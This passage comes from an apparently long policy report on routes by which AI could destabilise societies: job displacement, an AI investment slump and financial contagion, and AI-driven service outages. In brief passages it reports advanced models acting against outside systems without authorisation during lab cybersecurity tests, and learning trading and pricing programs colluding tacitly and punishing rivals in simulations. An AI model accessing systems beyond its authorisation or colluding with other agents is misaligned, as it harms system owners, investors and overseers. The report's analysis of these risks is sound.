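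Layoffs also reduce workers' later earnings more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the following decades if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. The same number of AI layoffs would therefore reduce long-term earnings much more during a recession.

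Young people who miss out on a first job may recover better. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years. They recovered partly by moving to better employers as the economy improved, so graduates might not recover this way if AI permanently removed the junior jobs in their profession.

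### Weaker demand and a smaller tax base

Lost wages can also hurt people who keep their jobs. Households that lose income spend less, so shops and restaurants earn less and may cut staff. Much of the money that employers save on wages goes to shareholders, who tend to spend a smaller share of any extra income, so total spending can fall even as AI allows the economy to produce more. Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates. For now, as Georgieva points out, investment in AI is raising demand. The danger would be greater if job losses grew just as that investment fell.

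An example with invented numbers shows how replacing a worker with AI can affect tax revenue. A worker earns $50,000, on which the government collects $15,000 in income tax and social contributions. The employer replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $10,000 and keeps the other $40,000 as profit, which the government taxes at 20 percent. The government now collects $8,000 instead of $15,000, and it may also have to pay the worker an unemployment benefit. If the AI supplier is abroad, its $10,000 may yield little tax at home. But if the worker soon finds a similar job, total revenue goes up.

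Personal income tax and social contributions provide about half of all tax revenue in OECD countries, so a lasting shift from wages to profits would affect government revenue. Georgieva says AI could "erode the tax base" even as it raises growth, and notes that government debt is already high.

Lost jobs could also lead to unrest even if displaced workers do not protest. A government short of revenue may cut pensions or public sector pay, and the people affected may then protest. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth examined European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that budget cuts tended to go with more riots, demonstrations and other unrest. They concluded that this was not simply because governments make cuts in recessions.

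### From grievance to votes and riots

The clearest case of labour-saving technology causing unrest is the Swing riots, which spread across rural England from 1830. Farm labourers earned much of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and machines were taking over this work. Labourers smashed the machines, burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth used old newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines, and found that these parishes had more riots. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil as a natural experiment. Heavy soil made a parish more likely to adopt the machines but should not otherwise have affected rioting, and parishes with heavy soil had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers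 could find other work and stronger where enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, had already made them poorer.

This is good evidence that the whole chain from lost jobs to mass unrest can happen. The state survived, and the authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. The riots may have strengthened the case for peaceful change. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that voters near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the next year.

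Those labourers were very poor, had no vote and could see the machine that was taking their work. Workers in today's rich democracies differ in all three respects, and the evidence about them mostly concerns voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They scored each person's exposure to robots by estimating which jobs that person would probably have held before robots arrived, how easily robots could do those jobs, and how quickly the country installed robots. They did not rely on current jobs because robots may already have pushed some people out of earlier ones. People with higher scores were more likely to support radical-right parties.

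Trade has had similar effects. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared American districts that faced more competition from Chinese imports with those that faced less. The harder-hit districts moved towards Republicans in congressional and presidential elections. Moderate Democrats lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and to liberal Democrats in areas where minorities were the majority.

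These shifts in voting are ordinary political change, not instability, and elections may even make riots less likely by giving people another way to remove a government. A vote can lead to instability if the winners then dismantle courts or cancel elections, but that step has its own causes, and neither study of voting tested it.

Spain shows that a democracy can survive very high unemployment. Its unemployment rate passed 26 percent in 2013, far higher than in any of the earlier calculations. Huge, mostly peaceful protests had begun in 2011, and new parties later ended the dominance of the two main parties, but Spaniards changed their governments through elections and parliament.

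Experiments suggest that the prospect of AI replacing workers is more likely to reduce trust in democracy than to cause revolt. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as Labor-Replacing Reduces Democratic Legitimacy*, analysed survey data from 38 European countries and found that people who thought AI destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read that AI would replace workers expressed less trust in democracy than people who read that it would create jobs. They were also less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Lower trust makes a democracy more vulnerable, but people who withdraw from politics are less likely to organise a protest movement. The experiments measured only what people said soon after reading a text, so they do not show how people would act after a year without work.

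Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also blame someone else for the loss. In three survey experiments, Zhang (2022, *No Rage Against the Machines*) told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. If displaced workers blame foreigners, AI could contribute to a conflict over immigration even if nobody involved mentions AI.

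People with grievances need to organise before they can sustain action. The Digital Economist's *The First-Rung Problem*, a think-tank brief, notes that unions of screenwriters, actors and dockworkers have already negotiated contract terms on AI. Bargaining gives workers an alternative to unrest, though a strike puts less pressure on employers if AI can do the strikers' work. Young people who never found a job have no workplace to organise in.

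The brief also ranks ten countries on an "AI Anxiety Index", which combines exposure, fear of job losses and distrust of institutions. It gives fear the largest weight on the assumption that fear drives political backlash, so the index cannot serve as evidence for that link.

### Is the backlash against AI about jobs?

Opposition to AI is already organised, most visibly against data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states and found that local resistance had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of green space, and mostly pursued these complaints through planning meetings, lawsuits and local elections.

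Neighbours would have these grievances about any large, noisy building that used as much power. Fear of losing work may still add to the hostility. One test would be whether, within the same county, residents in exposed occupations oppose a data centre more than others who live equally close to it. Comparing counties would be less useful, because developers choose where to build.

There has also been some violence. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Days later, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to prosecutors, the man had written about the danger that AI would wipe out humanity. That grievance is very different from losing a job, so counting the attack as an early sign of the labour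 route would misclassify it.

Two attacks are also far from mass unrest. They matter more as possible triggers, since an assassination could provoke a crackdown or inspire imitators whatever the attacker's motive. Separate grievances could merge too. A movement that began over electricity bills would already have local groups, leaders and mailing lists, so people who later lost their jobs could join it instead of starting their own.

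### What could break the chain

AI creates work as well as removing it. In the Danish survey, about 17 percent of chatbot users at employers with AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Georgieva (2026) reports in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* that one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies lists at least one new skill.

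But new tasks do not always go to the people who lost the old ones. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that advertised wages are higher for jobs requiring AI skills, and that the spread of these skills is associated with lower employment in occupations where AI is more likely to replace people than to assist them. In the Asian economies that the IMF studied, only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and Lee notes that they showed no tendency to move into work less exposed to AI.

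Slow adoption would help too. A firm that needs 2 percent fewer people each year can often shrink by not replacing those who retire. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, accepts that new technology sometimes takes decades to raise productivity, but says in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that he does not expect that this time.

Even if adoption is gradual on average, job losses may come in bursts. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that most of the loss of routine American jobs since the 1980s happened in or around recessions. AI might therefore have little visible effect on employment for years and then a large one in the next downturn.

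Income support is another possible safeguard. If AI displaces 2 percent of the workforce each year and people take eighteen months to find work, 3 percent of the workforce will be out of work because of AI at any given time. Paying each of them half the average wage would cost 1.5 percent of the total wage bill, or somewhat under 1 percent of national income. Most rich countries could afford that, although they would also be collecting less tax.

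Eligibility is a harder problem. Unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent work, so young people looking for a first job, the group in which researchers have found the clearest signs of harm, would usually get nothing. Most American states also pay it for at most 26 weeks, which would cover six months of unemployment but only a third of an eighteen-month spell.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a July 2026 statement on preparing for AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. As quoted by the Associated Press, it says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring "large-scale job displacement", as well as major gains in living standards.

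This is a warning about what could happen, not a forecast of mass unemployment or unrest. The signatories do not all expect the same future. Daron Acemoglu signed, although he estimates that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years (cited in Humlum and Vestergaard). The signatories' agreement is a good reason for governments to prepare, but it adds no evidence on any step in the causal chain.

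Korinek argues for acting early because steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. He adds that governments cannot improvise institutions in the middle of the change. But they have sometimes done so. In March 2020 Britain announced a scheme to pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them because of the pandemic, and it opened for claims a month later. That scheme, however, kept people attached to jobs they were expected to return to, while workers displaced by AI would need support until they found different ones.

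## Testing the financial route from an AI investment slump to a crisis

The financial route could begin even if AI never cost anyone a job. It starts when AI earns less than investors and lenders expected:

AI revenue disappoints → AI shares fall → AI firms default and investors lose money → lenders cut credit → companies and households spend less → recession

The dot-com crash went through the first two steps but led only to a mild recession, so most of the uncertainty lies in the middle of this chain. The outcome depends on who has borrowed, who has lent to them, and how much those lenders can afford to lose.

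### Why revenue might disappoint

Georgieva expects investment in AI to exceed what was spent on building the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. For years, large technology companies paid for most of it out of their revenues, but West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that the industry increasingly relies on complex and opaque financial instruments. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after investing, is falling fast. They therefore have to borrow more to keep building.

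The economist Storm argues that the $5 trillion of data-centre investment planned for 2026 to 2030 will not pay off, partly because the strategy of scaling up AI models must fail. Models have kept improving, which counts against that premise, but the investment could still earn too little revenue. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI could succeed without investment on the hyperscalers' scale, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), a Chinese press report.

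AI chips also lose value quickly. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) cites an OECD estimate that the computing power a dollar buys from the leading chips grows by 49 percent a year. At that rate, computing power that costs $100 today would cost about $45 in two years and $30 in three. A company that borrowed to buy chips could soon owe more than they are worth, and would then find it hard to borrow against them again. Old chips can still earn money while computing power is scarce, so the danger is greatest if demand weakens.

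### How circular financing spreads a loss

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, which then buys the company's products. For example, a hyperscaler might buy shares in an AI developer that rents the hyperscaler's data centres. Both sides can benefit, since the developer gets computing power it could not otherwise afford. But if the developer gets into trouble, the hyperscaler loses money on both its shares and its sales.

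An example with three invented firms shows how such a loss can reach businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Cumulus owns a data centre worth $80 billion and has bought $20 billion of shares in Delphi, an AI developer. In return, Delphi has promised to rent the data centre for $10 billion a year. Cumulus owes $60 billion to a bank called Harbour, which has lent another $140 billion to ordinary businesses. Harbour has $16 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. This is exactly the minimum its regulator requires, which is 8 percent of its $200 billion in loans.

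Delphi could pay its first two years' rent out of Cumulus's own $20 billion without having a single customer. Investors who saw only Cumulus's revenue might conclude that demand for AI was strong. Suppose they then learn that Delphi's sales are far below its forecasts:

1. Delphi's shares lose three-quarters of their value. Cumulus's stake falls from $20 billion to $5 billion.
2. Delphi halves its order. Other tenants will pay less, so the data centre is now worth $50 billion instead of $80 billion.
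3. Cumulus has assets of $55 billion and debts of $60 billion. It defaults, and Harbour gets back $55 billion and loses $5 billion.
4. Harbour's capital falls to $11 billion, which supports only $137.5 billion of loans (11 ÷ 0.08). It cannot lend out the $55 billion again, and it also has to withdraw $2.5 billion from its other customers.

| $ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulus's shares in Delphi | 20 | 5 |
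| Cumulus's data centre | 80 | 50 |
| Cumulus's debt to Harbour | 60 | 60 |
| Cumulus's capital | 40 | −5 |
| Harbour's capital | 16 | 11 |
| The most Harbour can lend | 200 | 137.5 |

A loss of $5 billion has cut Harbour's lending by $62.5 billion. The loan went bad because of the circular deal. If Cumulus had kept its $20 billion in cash and someone else had invested in Delphi, Cumulus would have had $70 billion after the slump and could have repaid Harbour in full. Real banks usually have more capital than the minimum and lend a much smaller share of their money to any one customer, so most could absorb a default like this more easily.

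In work for the IMF, Vamvakidis and Wu count 14 circular deals since 2023, which combined roughly $300 billion of equity with $650 billion of debt and secured the investors promises of $1.4 trillion in revenue. According to Stan, the equity went to financially weaker AI firms, which hold about $320 billion of the debt. Stan adds that a handful of these firms account for most of the financing and the promised revenue. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the revenue tied to them is also in doubt.

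The $1.4 trillion consists of orders for services and chips. It doesn't measure possible losses, because a supplier that loses an order may also save much of the cost of filling it. The debt is a better measure of the risk to lenders. In April 2026, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* described the effect of a slowdown in AI investment on financial stability as modest for now. Six months later, the IMF named an AI correction as one of its three main risks, which suggests that its staff had become more worried.

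### From falling shares to scarce credit

Seven American technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make up more than 35 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. 金融界 reports that their share was 12 percent ten years earlier. If all seven lost 40 percent of their value and all other stocks stayed flat, the index would fall by 14 percent.

Borrowing by investors could make the fall steeper. Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares, half of it bought with a loan, and the lender caps the loan at half the value of the shares. If prices fall by 20 percent, the investor has $80 of shares and still owes $50. To get back within the limit, the investor has to sell $20 of shares, a quarter of the holding, and repay part of the loan. If many investors sell at once, prices fall again. Stan reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and margin loans (loans for buying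 shares) together equal about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP.

A fall in share prices can stop a business such as a bakery from getting a loan only if the losses reach lenders. One possible path is private credit, in which investment funds rather than banks lend to companies. In *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman expects private credit to supply over $1 trillion of AI debt, compared with a total private credit market of about $3 trillion.

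The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that Blackstone, KKR and three other large managers have already limited withdrawals from some of these funds as investors grew nervous. Such limits frustrate investors but keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry. Hurried sales are what made the run on Silicon Valley Bank so destructive. The IMF expected the wider effects to be contained. However, Vamvakidis and Wu point out that some funds have promised to lend to companies on demand. In a crisis, many companies could ask for that money at once, when the funds were short of cash.

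These lenders could also suffer losses if AI succeeds. In April the IMF was concerned about heavily indebted companies whose business AI might disrupt. A fund that has lent to both data centres and software firms that AI is undercutting could lose money whether or not AI meets expectations.

Banks matter most, because they take deposits and lend to almost everyone else. The IMF runs stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would have left after a hypothetical shock. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, the world's banks as a group remained resilient in the latest adverse scenario, but banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require. The figure was 18 percent a year earlier.

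The tests covered both an AI-led correction and a further rise in government bond yields, according to World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), which is hostile to the IMF but quotes its report. Higher yields, which weakened Silicon Valley Bank, can weaken even a bank that has never lent to an AI company, so the 22 percent figure does not measure how many banks an AI slump alone would put in difficulty. A bank also does not necessarily fail when its capital drops below the limit. It may raise new capital, stop paying dividends or lend less, and if many banks lend less, credit becomes scarce.

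The same article also reports that American banks' loans to other financial firms grew by 18 percent in 2026, and that the banks' exposure to private equity and private credit grew by 30 percent. The IMF does not think these exposures threaten the whole system on their own, but says they could cause significant losses under severe stress.

### How large a recession?

Several institutions have simulated how a fall in share prices would affect the economy. They made very different assumptions, so their results are estimates for different scenarios.

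The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028. In its December 2026 downside simulation, energy prices stay high, share prices fall around the world, and investors demand higher returns for taking risks. 冯 reports that together these reduce global growth in 2027 by about 0.7 percentage points, to roughly 2.6 percent. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026) gives a further reduction of 0.6 points for 2028. Expensive energy would slow growth even if AI shares did well, so only part of this effect is due to AI.

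Bloomberg's simulation is closer to a pure AI slump. Ana Galvao, a Bloomberg analyst, told 冯 that it assumes a 20 percent fall in American shares, a sharp rise in uncertainty, a wider gap between the interest rates that companies and governments pay, and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. In the simulation, global GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stops.

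Two other exercises give different results, one milder and one harsher. IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) cites a scenario from October 2025 with a moderate fall in AI share prices. Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction* reports that the rating agency Fitch examined a much larger fall in share prices generally.

| Simulation | Main assumptions | Result |
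|---|---|---|
| IMF | Moderate fall in AI shares; credit tightens | Global growth 0.4 percent lower |
| OECD | Energy stays expensive; shares fall worldwide; investors avoid risk | Global growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 |
| Bloomberg | US shares fall 20 percent; corporate borrowing costs more; data-centre building pauses | Global GDP 1.3 percent lower in the first year |
| Fitch | US shares fall 35 percent in six months, others 15 percent; confidence suffers | US GDP falls 0.6 percent in 2027; world growth below 1 percent |

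Even Fitch's US recession is mild compared with 2009, when US GDP fell by about 2.6 percent. But Galvao said that losses could be larger if the slump kept banks from working normally. Bloomberg's 1.3 percent figure is therefore for a serious slump without a banking crisis, and an analyst would have to include a banking crisis to estimate how bad this route could get.

Economists also disagree about how much households would cut back. In *AI briefing*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, Bivens estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. That would probably not push a healthy economy into recession. In an article that The Nightly published as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, *The Economist* calculates that a crash on the scale of the dot-com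 bust would cut American households' wealth by 8 percent and their spending by 1.6 percent of GDP, enough to cause a recession.

The two estimates differ partly because *The Economist* assumes a bigger crash. American households were worth roughly $175 trillion in 2025, so an 8 percent loss is about $14 trillion. *The Economist*'s figures also imply that people spend about 3.5 cents less for each dollar they lose, compared with 2 cents in Bivens's estimate. At 2 cents, a $14 trillion loss would reduce spending by only about 0.9 percent of GDP. Whether a crash alone would cause a recession therefore depends heavily on how much people cut spending for each dollar they lose, which economists know only roughly.

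The damage would also spread unevenly. 金融界 reports that the IMF expects Asian markets to suffer most outside the United States, and Britain and the euro area to suffer less. Some Asian economies own American shares and make the chips used in American data centres, so they would both lose money on their shares and sell fewer chips.

### What could contain the damage

There are good reasons to think that a fall in AI shares would not cause a crisis. The companies leading the boom have had exceptional earnings growth, whereas many dot-com firms had no profits. The largest could repay their debts with income from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. Banks as a group still had enough capital in the IMF's adverse scenario. In early 2026, the war in the Middle East brought global share prices down by 8 percent without causing a panic.

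Some of the earnings come from the boom itself, which makes them less reassuring. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker records the sale at once, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over several years. Profits across the industry therefore rise while investment is growing. The OECD notes that more investment and higher prices for data-centre parts have raised the profits and share prices of a few producers. If the hyperscalers stopped buying, those profits would fall just when investors were relying on them. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, are less profitable than the hyperscalers and have more debt, so they are more likely to default first.

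Bank capital is stronger protection because it can absorb losses whatever their cause. But the average capital level hides differences between banks, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed that depositors do not wait to see whether the system as a whole is sound. Supervisors could limit this danger in advance. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private credit funds, and capping such loans.

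Governments and central banks would almost certainly respond. After the dot-com crash, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers now have much less room to support the economy, because public debt is high and inflation has returned. A slump would reduce inflation, giving central banks some room to cut rates, though less if energy prices stayed high. That limit adds to the danger of the OECD's simulated combination of expensive energy and falling AI shares.

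A fall in AI shares large enough to slow the world economy is plausible, and the evidence for each step leading to such a slowdown is fairly good. The evidence that it would cause a banking crisis is much weaker. Such a crisis would require large losses at banks or at funds that banks depend on, and the published figures do not show who would bear most of the losses on AI debt.

### When trading systems act alike

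AI could also disturb markets even while AI companies are thriving. If many funds let similar AI systems decide when to trade, the systems might all sell at once. This route is separate from an investment slump and has its own evidence.

Something similar happened with simpler software in August 2007. Many hedge funds that used mathematical models to pick shares lost heavily over three days, though their strategies recovered much of the loss on the fourth. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds probably sold quickly to raise cash, which moved prices against other funds that owned similar shares and led them to sell too.

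Researchers have begun to test whether language models would herd when trading, which means ignoring their own information and copying other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clues and copied others less than the human professionals in the original experiment did. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, they herded in situations where copying was profitable.

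This is mildly reassuring about copying. The bigger worry is that a thousand funds in a real market might use the same model to interpret the same central bank statement, and all reach the same conclusion without looking at what the others did. The experiment does not settle this, because each trader had a different clue. A better test would give many copies of one model the same news and compare the spread of their decisions with that of a mixed group of models or people.

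The instructions that owners give their systems also matter. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market in which some language models were told to look for underpriced shares and others to follow price trends. The models mostly kept to their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Funds with different strategies might therefore act differently even if they used the same model.

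Other experiments have found that algorithms can learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete on price for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

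In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar result for share trading. In their simulations, learning programs that had private information about a share traded it less aggressively than they would have in competition, and so made larger profits. Some learned to punish rivals that traded too much. Others reached the same result by mistake, because a few bad outcomes had taught all of them to avoid aggressive trading.

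Collusion of this kind takes money from other investors but is not itself a crisis. It could make a crisis worse, because Dou and colleagues found that it also makes the market less liquid, meaning that a sale of a given size moves the price further. Forced selling, described earlier, would then push prices down more. All this evidence comes from simulations, mostly with programs much simpler than today's language models, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it is already happening. Trading halts would also give people time to intervene, and a flash crash becomes a financial crisis only if it bankrupts firms that others depend on before prices recover.

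### From a financial crisis to political instability

The best evidence on the political effects of financial crises comes from *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016), which covers about 100 crises and more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, so a party with 10 percent of the vote would typically have risen to 13 percent. Governments' majorities shrank and parliaments became more fragmented, which made governing harder. Riots and anti-government demonstrations also became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

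Funke and colleagues did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that did not involve a financial crisis. The political danger of an AI investment slump therefore depends mainly on whether banks fail. A slump that wiped out shareholders and slowed growth for two years would probably have much smaller political effects than one that forced governments to rescue lenders.

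Funke and colleagues suggest that people may see a financial crisis as the result of policy failures and favouritism, and that bailouts are unpopular. A bailout after an AI bust could cause particular anger, because the government might be rescuing lenders to companies whose products voters blamed for taking their jobs. No study has tested this combination of a bailout and blame for job losses.

By this report's definition, a rise in the far-right vote is not in itself instability. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008, and large protests followed, some of them violent. The government resigned in January 2009, and Icelanders elected a new one in April. The unrest may count as instability, but the change of government does not.

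Germany in the early 1930s is the worst case. Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, failed in July 1931. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compares German cities whose firms depended on Danatbank with other German cities. Incomes fell more and the Nazi vote rose more in the exposed cities. The bank's manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jews for the crisis. The effect on votes was strongest in cities with a history of antisemitism.

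This is strong evidence that a bank failure can help an extremist party win votes. But German democracy was already very weak. Unemployment was extremely high, parties had private armies, and the president had been ruling by emergency decree since 1930. Most of the crises that Funke and colleagues studied did not end in the collapse of a democracy, so an AI-driven banking crisis would be a serious danger mainly in countries whose political institutions were already weak.

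## Testing the disruption route from failed services to lost confidence

A bank with no bad loans can still face a run if its customers cannot reach their money. The disruption route starts with a technical failure of this kind:

AI helps an attacker, or a shared AI system fails → an essential service stops → backups run out → people lose confidence in their bank or government → a bank run, mass unrest or a change of power

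Services fail often, so there is plenty of evidence about how long outages last and how organisations recover. There is much less evidence about when an outage leads people to lose confidence in a bank or a government, and the best of it comes from cases that did not involve AI.

### How AI could interrupt a service

Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in software. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes British financial authorities as saying in May that current models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and work faster and more cheaply. An attack on a payment company could leave shops unable to take cards. Power or water engineers might have to shut down equipment they could no longer monitor, and a tax office that lost its records could not collect taxes or send refunds.

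A service can also stop without an attack. Suppose a benefits office replaces most of its caseworkers with an AI system, which then starts rejecting valid claims. The office has to switch the system off, but it no longer has the staff to process claims by hand. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) points out that only a few companies build the models that other industries depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to the software built on it.

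Governments can cut off access too. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that such orders threaten Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure, because defenders increasingly need these models.

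Sharing a supplier makes simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail in the same month is one in 100 billion billion. If every outage comes from one supplier that all ten use, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the shared supplier fails, customers cannot turn to another of the ten banks.

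### How much AI has contributed so far

Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70 percent of reported cases in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. The share was less than half as large in 2021, when providers usually had almost 300 days to respond. They say AI could speed up both attacks and defences, but they do not attribute the change to AI.

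The percentage of surprise attacks could rise even if their number did not. Suppose attackers exploited 100 flaws in a year, 30 of them before the provider had time to respond. If faster patching later cut the other 70 to 12, the share of surprise attacks would rise from 30 to 71 percent (30 ÷ 42). An analyst therefore needs to know the number of attacks and the damage they did, as well as the percentage.

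Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026, his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of the risks from frontier AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey called on firms to prepare for several companies to fail at once, and warned about the financial system's dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

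Bailey's warning followed incidents in which advanced models acted against outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. These incidents are direct evidence that AI agents can do this even when nobody intends an attack, but unauthorised access is several steps short of a national outage. Martin also notes that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, while nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The warning is a well-informed judgment about what could happen, rather than evidence of harm that AI has already done.

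According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, the AI Security Institute estimates that the cyber capabilities of frontier models double every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. But Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that people can know AI helps with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe it will make attacks. Victims may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI, so a lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that AI has made little difference.

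### When an outage is more than a costly incident

The 2025 cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was costly but did not cause instability. The company stopped production for about five weeks from the start of September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The Office for National Statistics reported that vehicle production fell by 28.6 percent in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP growth. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support suppliers, and production resumed. Neither the Centre nor the Office for National Statistics attributed the attack to AI.

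The OECD has modelled larger incidents in the United States, ranging from the failure of AI systems inside commercial software to AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. It estimates losses of $11 billion to $85 billion per incident, depending on the scenario. The American economy produces more than $80 billion of goods and services a day, so even the highest estimate is about one day's output.

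An outage is more likely to lead to instability if it is long and widespread and leaves people with few substitutes. Even a short outage may do so if people's confidence does not recover once service is restored. In 2022, criminals disabled Costa Rica's government tax and customs systems, some of them for weeks. The president declared a national emergency, and the attackers called on Costa Ricans to overthrow him, but no uprising followed. Customs officials could fall back on paper forms, and most people had electricity, water and working banks throughout.

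Failed services helped bring down Madagascar's government in 2025. Protests over persistent water and power cuts began in late September. Security forces killed some protesters, an army unit joined the crowds, and a colonel from that unit took power on 14 October. The shortages had lasted for years and came from a poor country's failing infrastructure, not from a cyberattack or AI. The case supports the link from lost services to political instability, but it is weak evidence about a sudden outage in a richer country that could restore supply within days.

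### Costing a three-month power cut

Much larger estimates of damage usually assume a much longer outage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, use economic losses to compare scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They put the cost of one of these, a three-month power cut, at about $2.26 trillion, roughly 7 percent of a year's American output. The calculation is:

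loss = electricity not supplied × value of lost load

The value of lost load is the cost to customers of going without one unit of electricity. At an illustrative $10,000 per megawatt-hour, a loss of $2.26 trillion would mean customers went without 226 million megawatt-hours, between a fifth and a quarter of what the United States uses in three months.

If the area without power and the value of lost load stay the same, the loss is proportional to the length of the power cut. A loss of $2.26 trillion over 90 days is about $25 billion a day:

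| Length of power cut | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $25 billion |
| 1 week | $176 billion |
| 30 days | $753 billion |
| 90 days | $2.26 trillion |

At this rate, the OECD's highest estimate of $85 billion would cover a power cut of about three and a half days, so the two estimates could both be consistent with the same daily cost. If engineers restored power steadily over the 90 days instead of all at once at the end, the total would fall by half, to $1.13 trillion.

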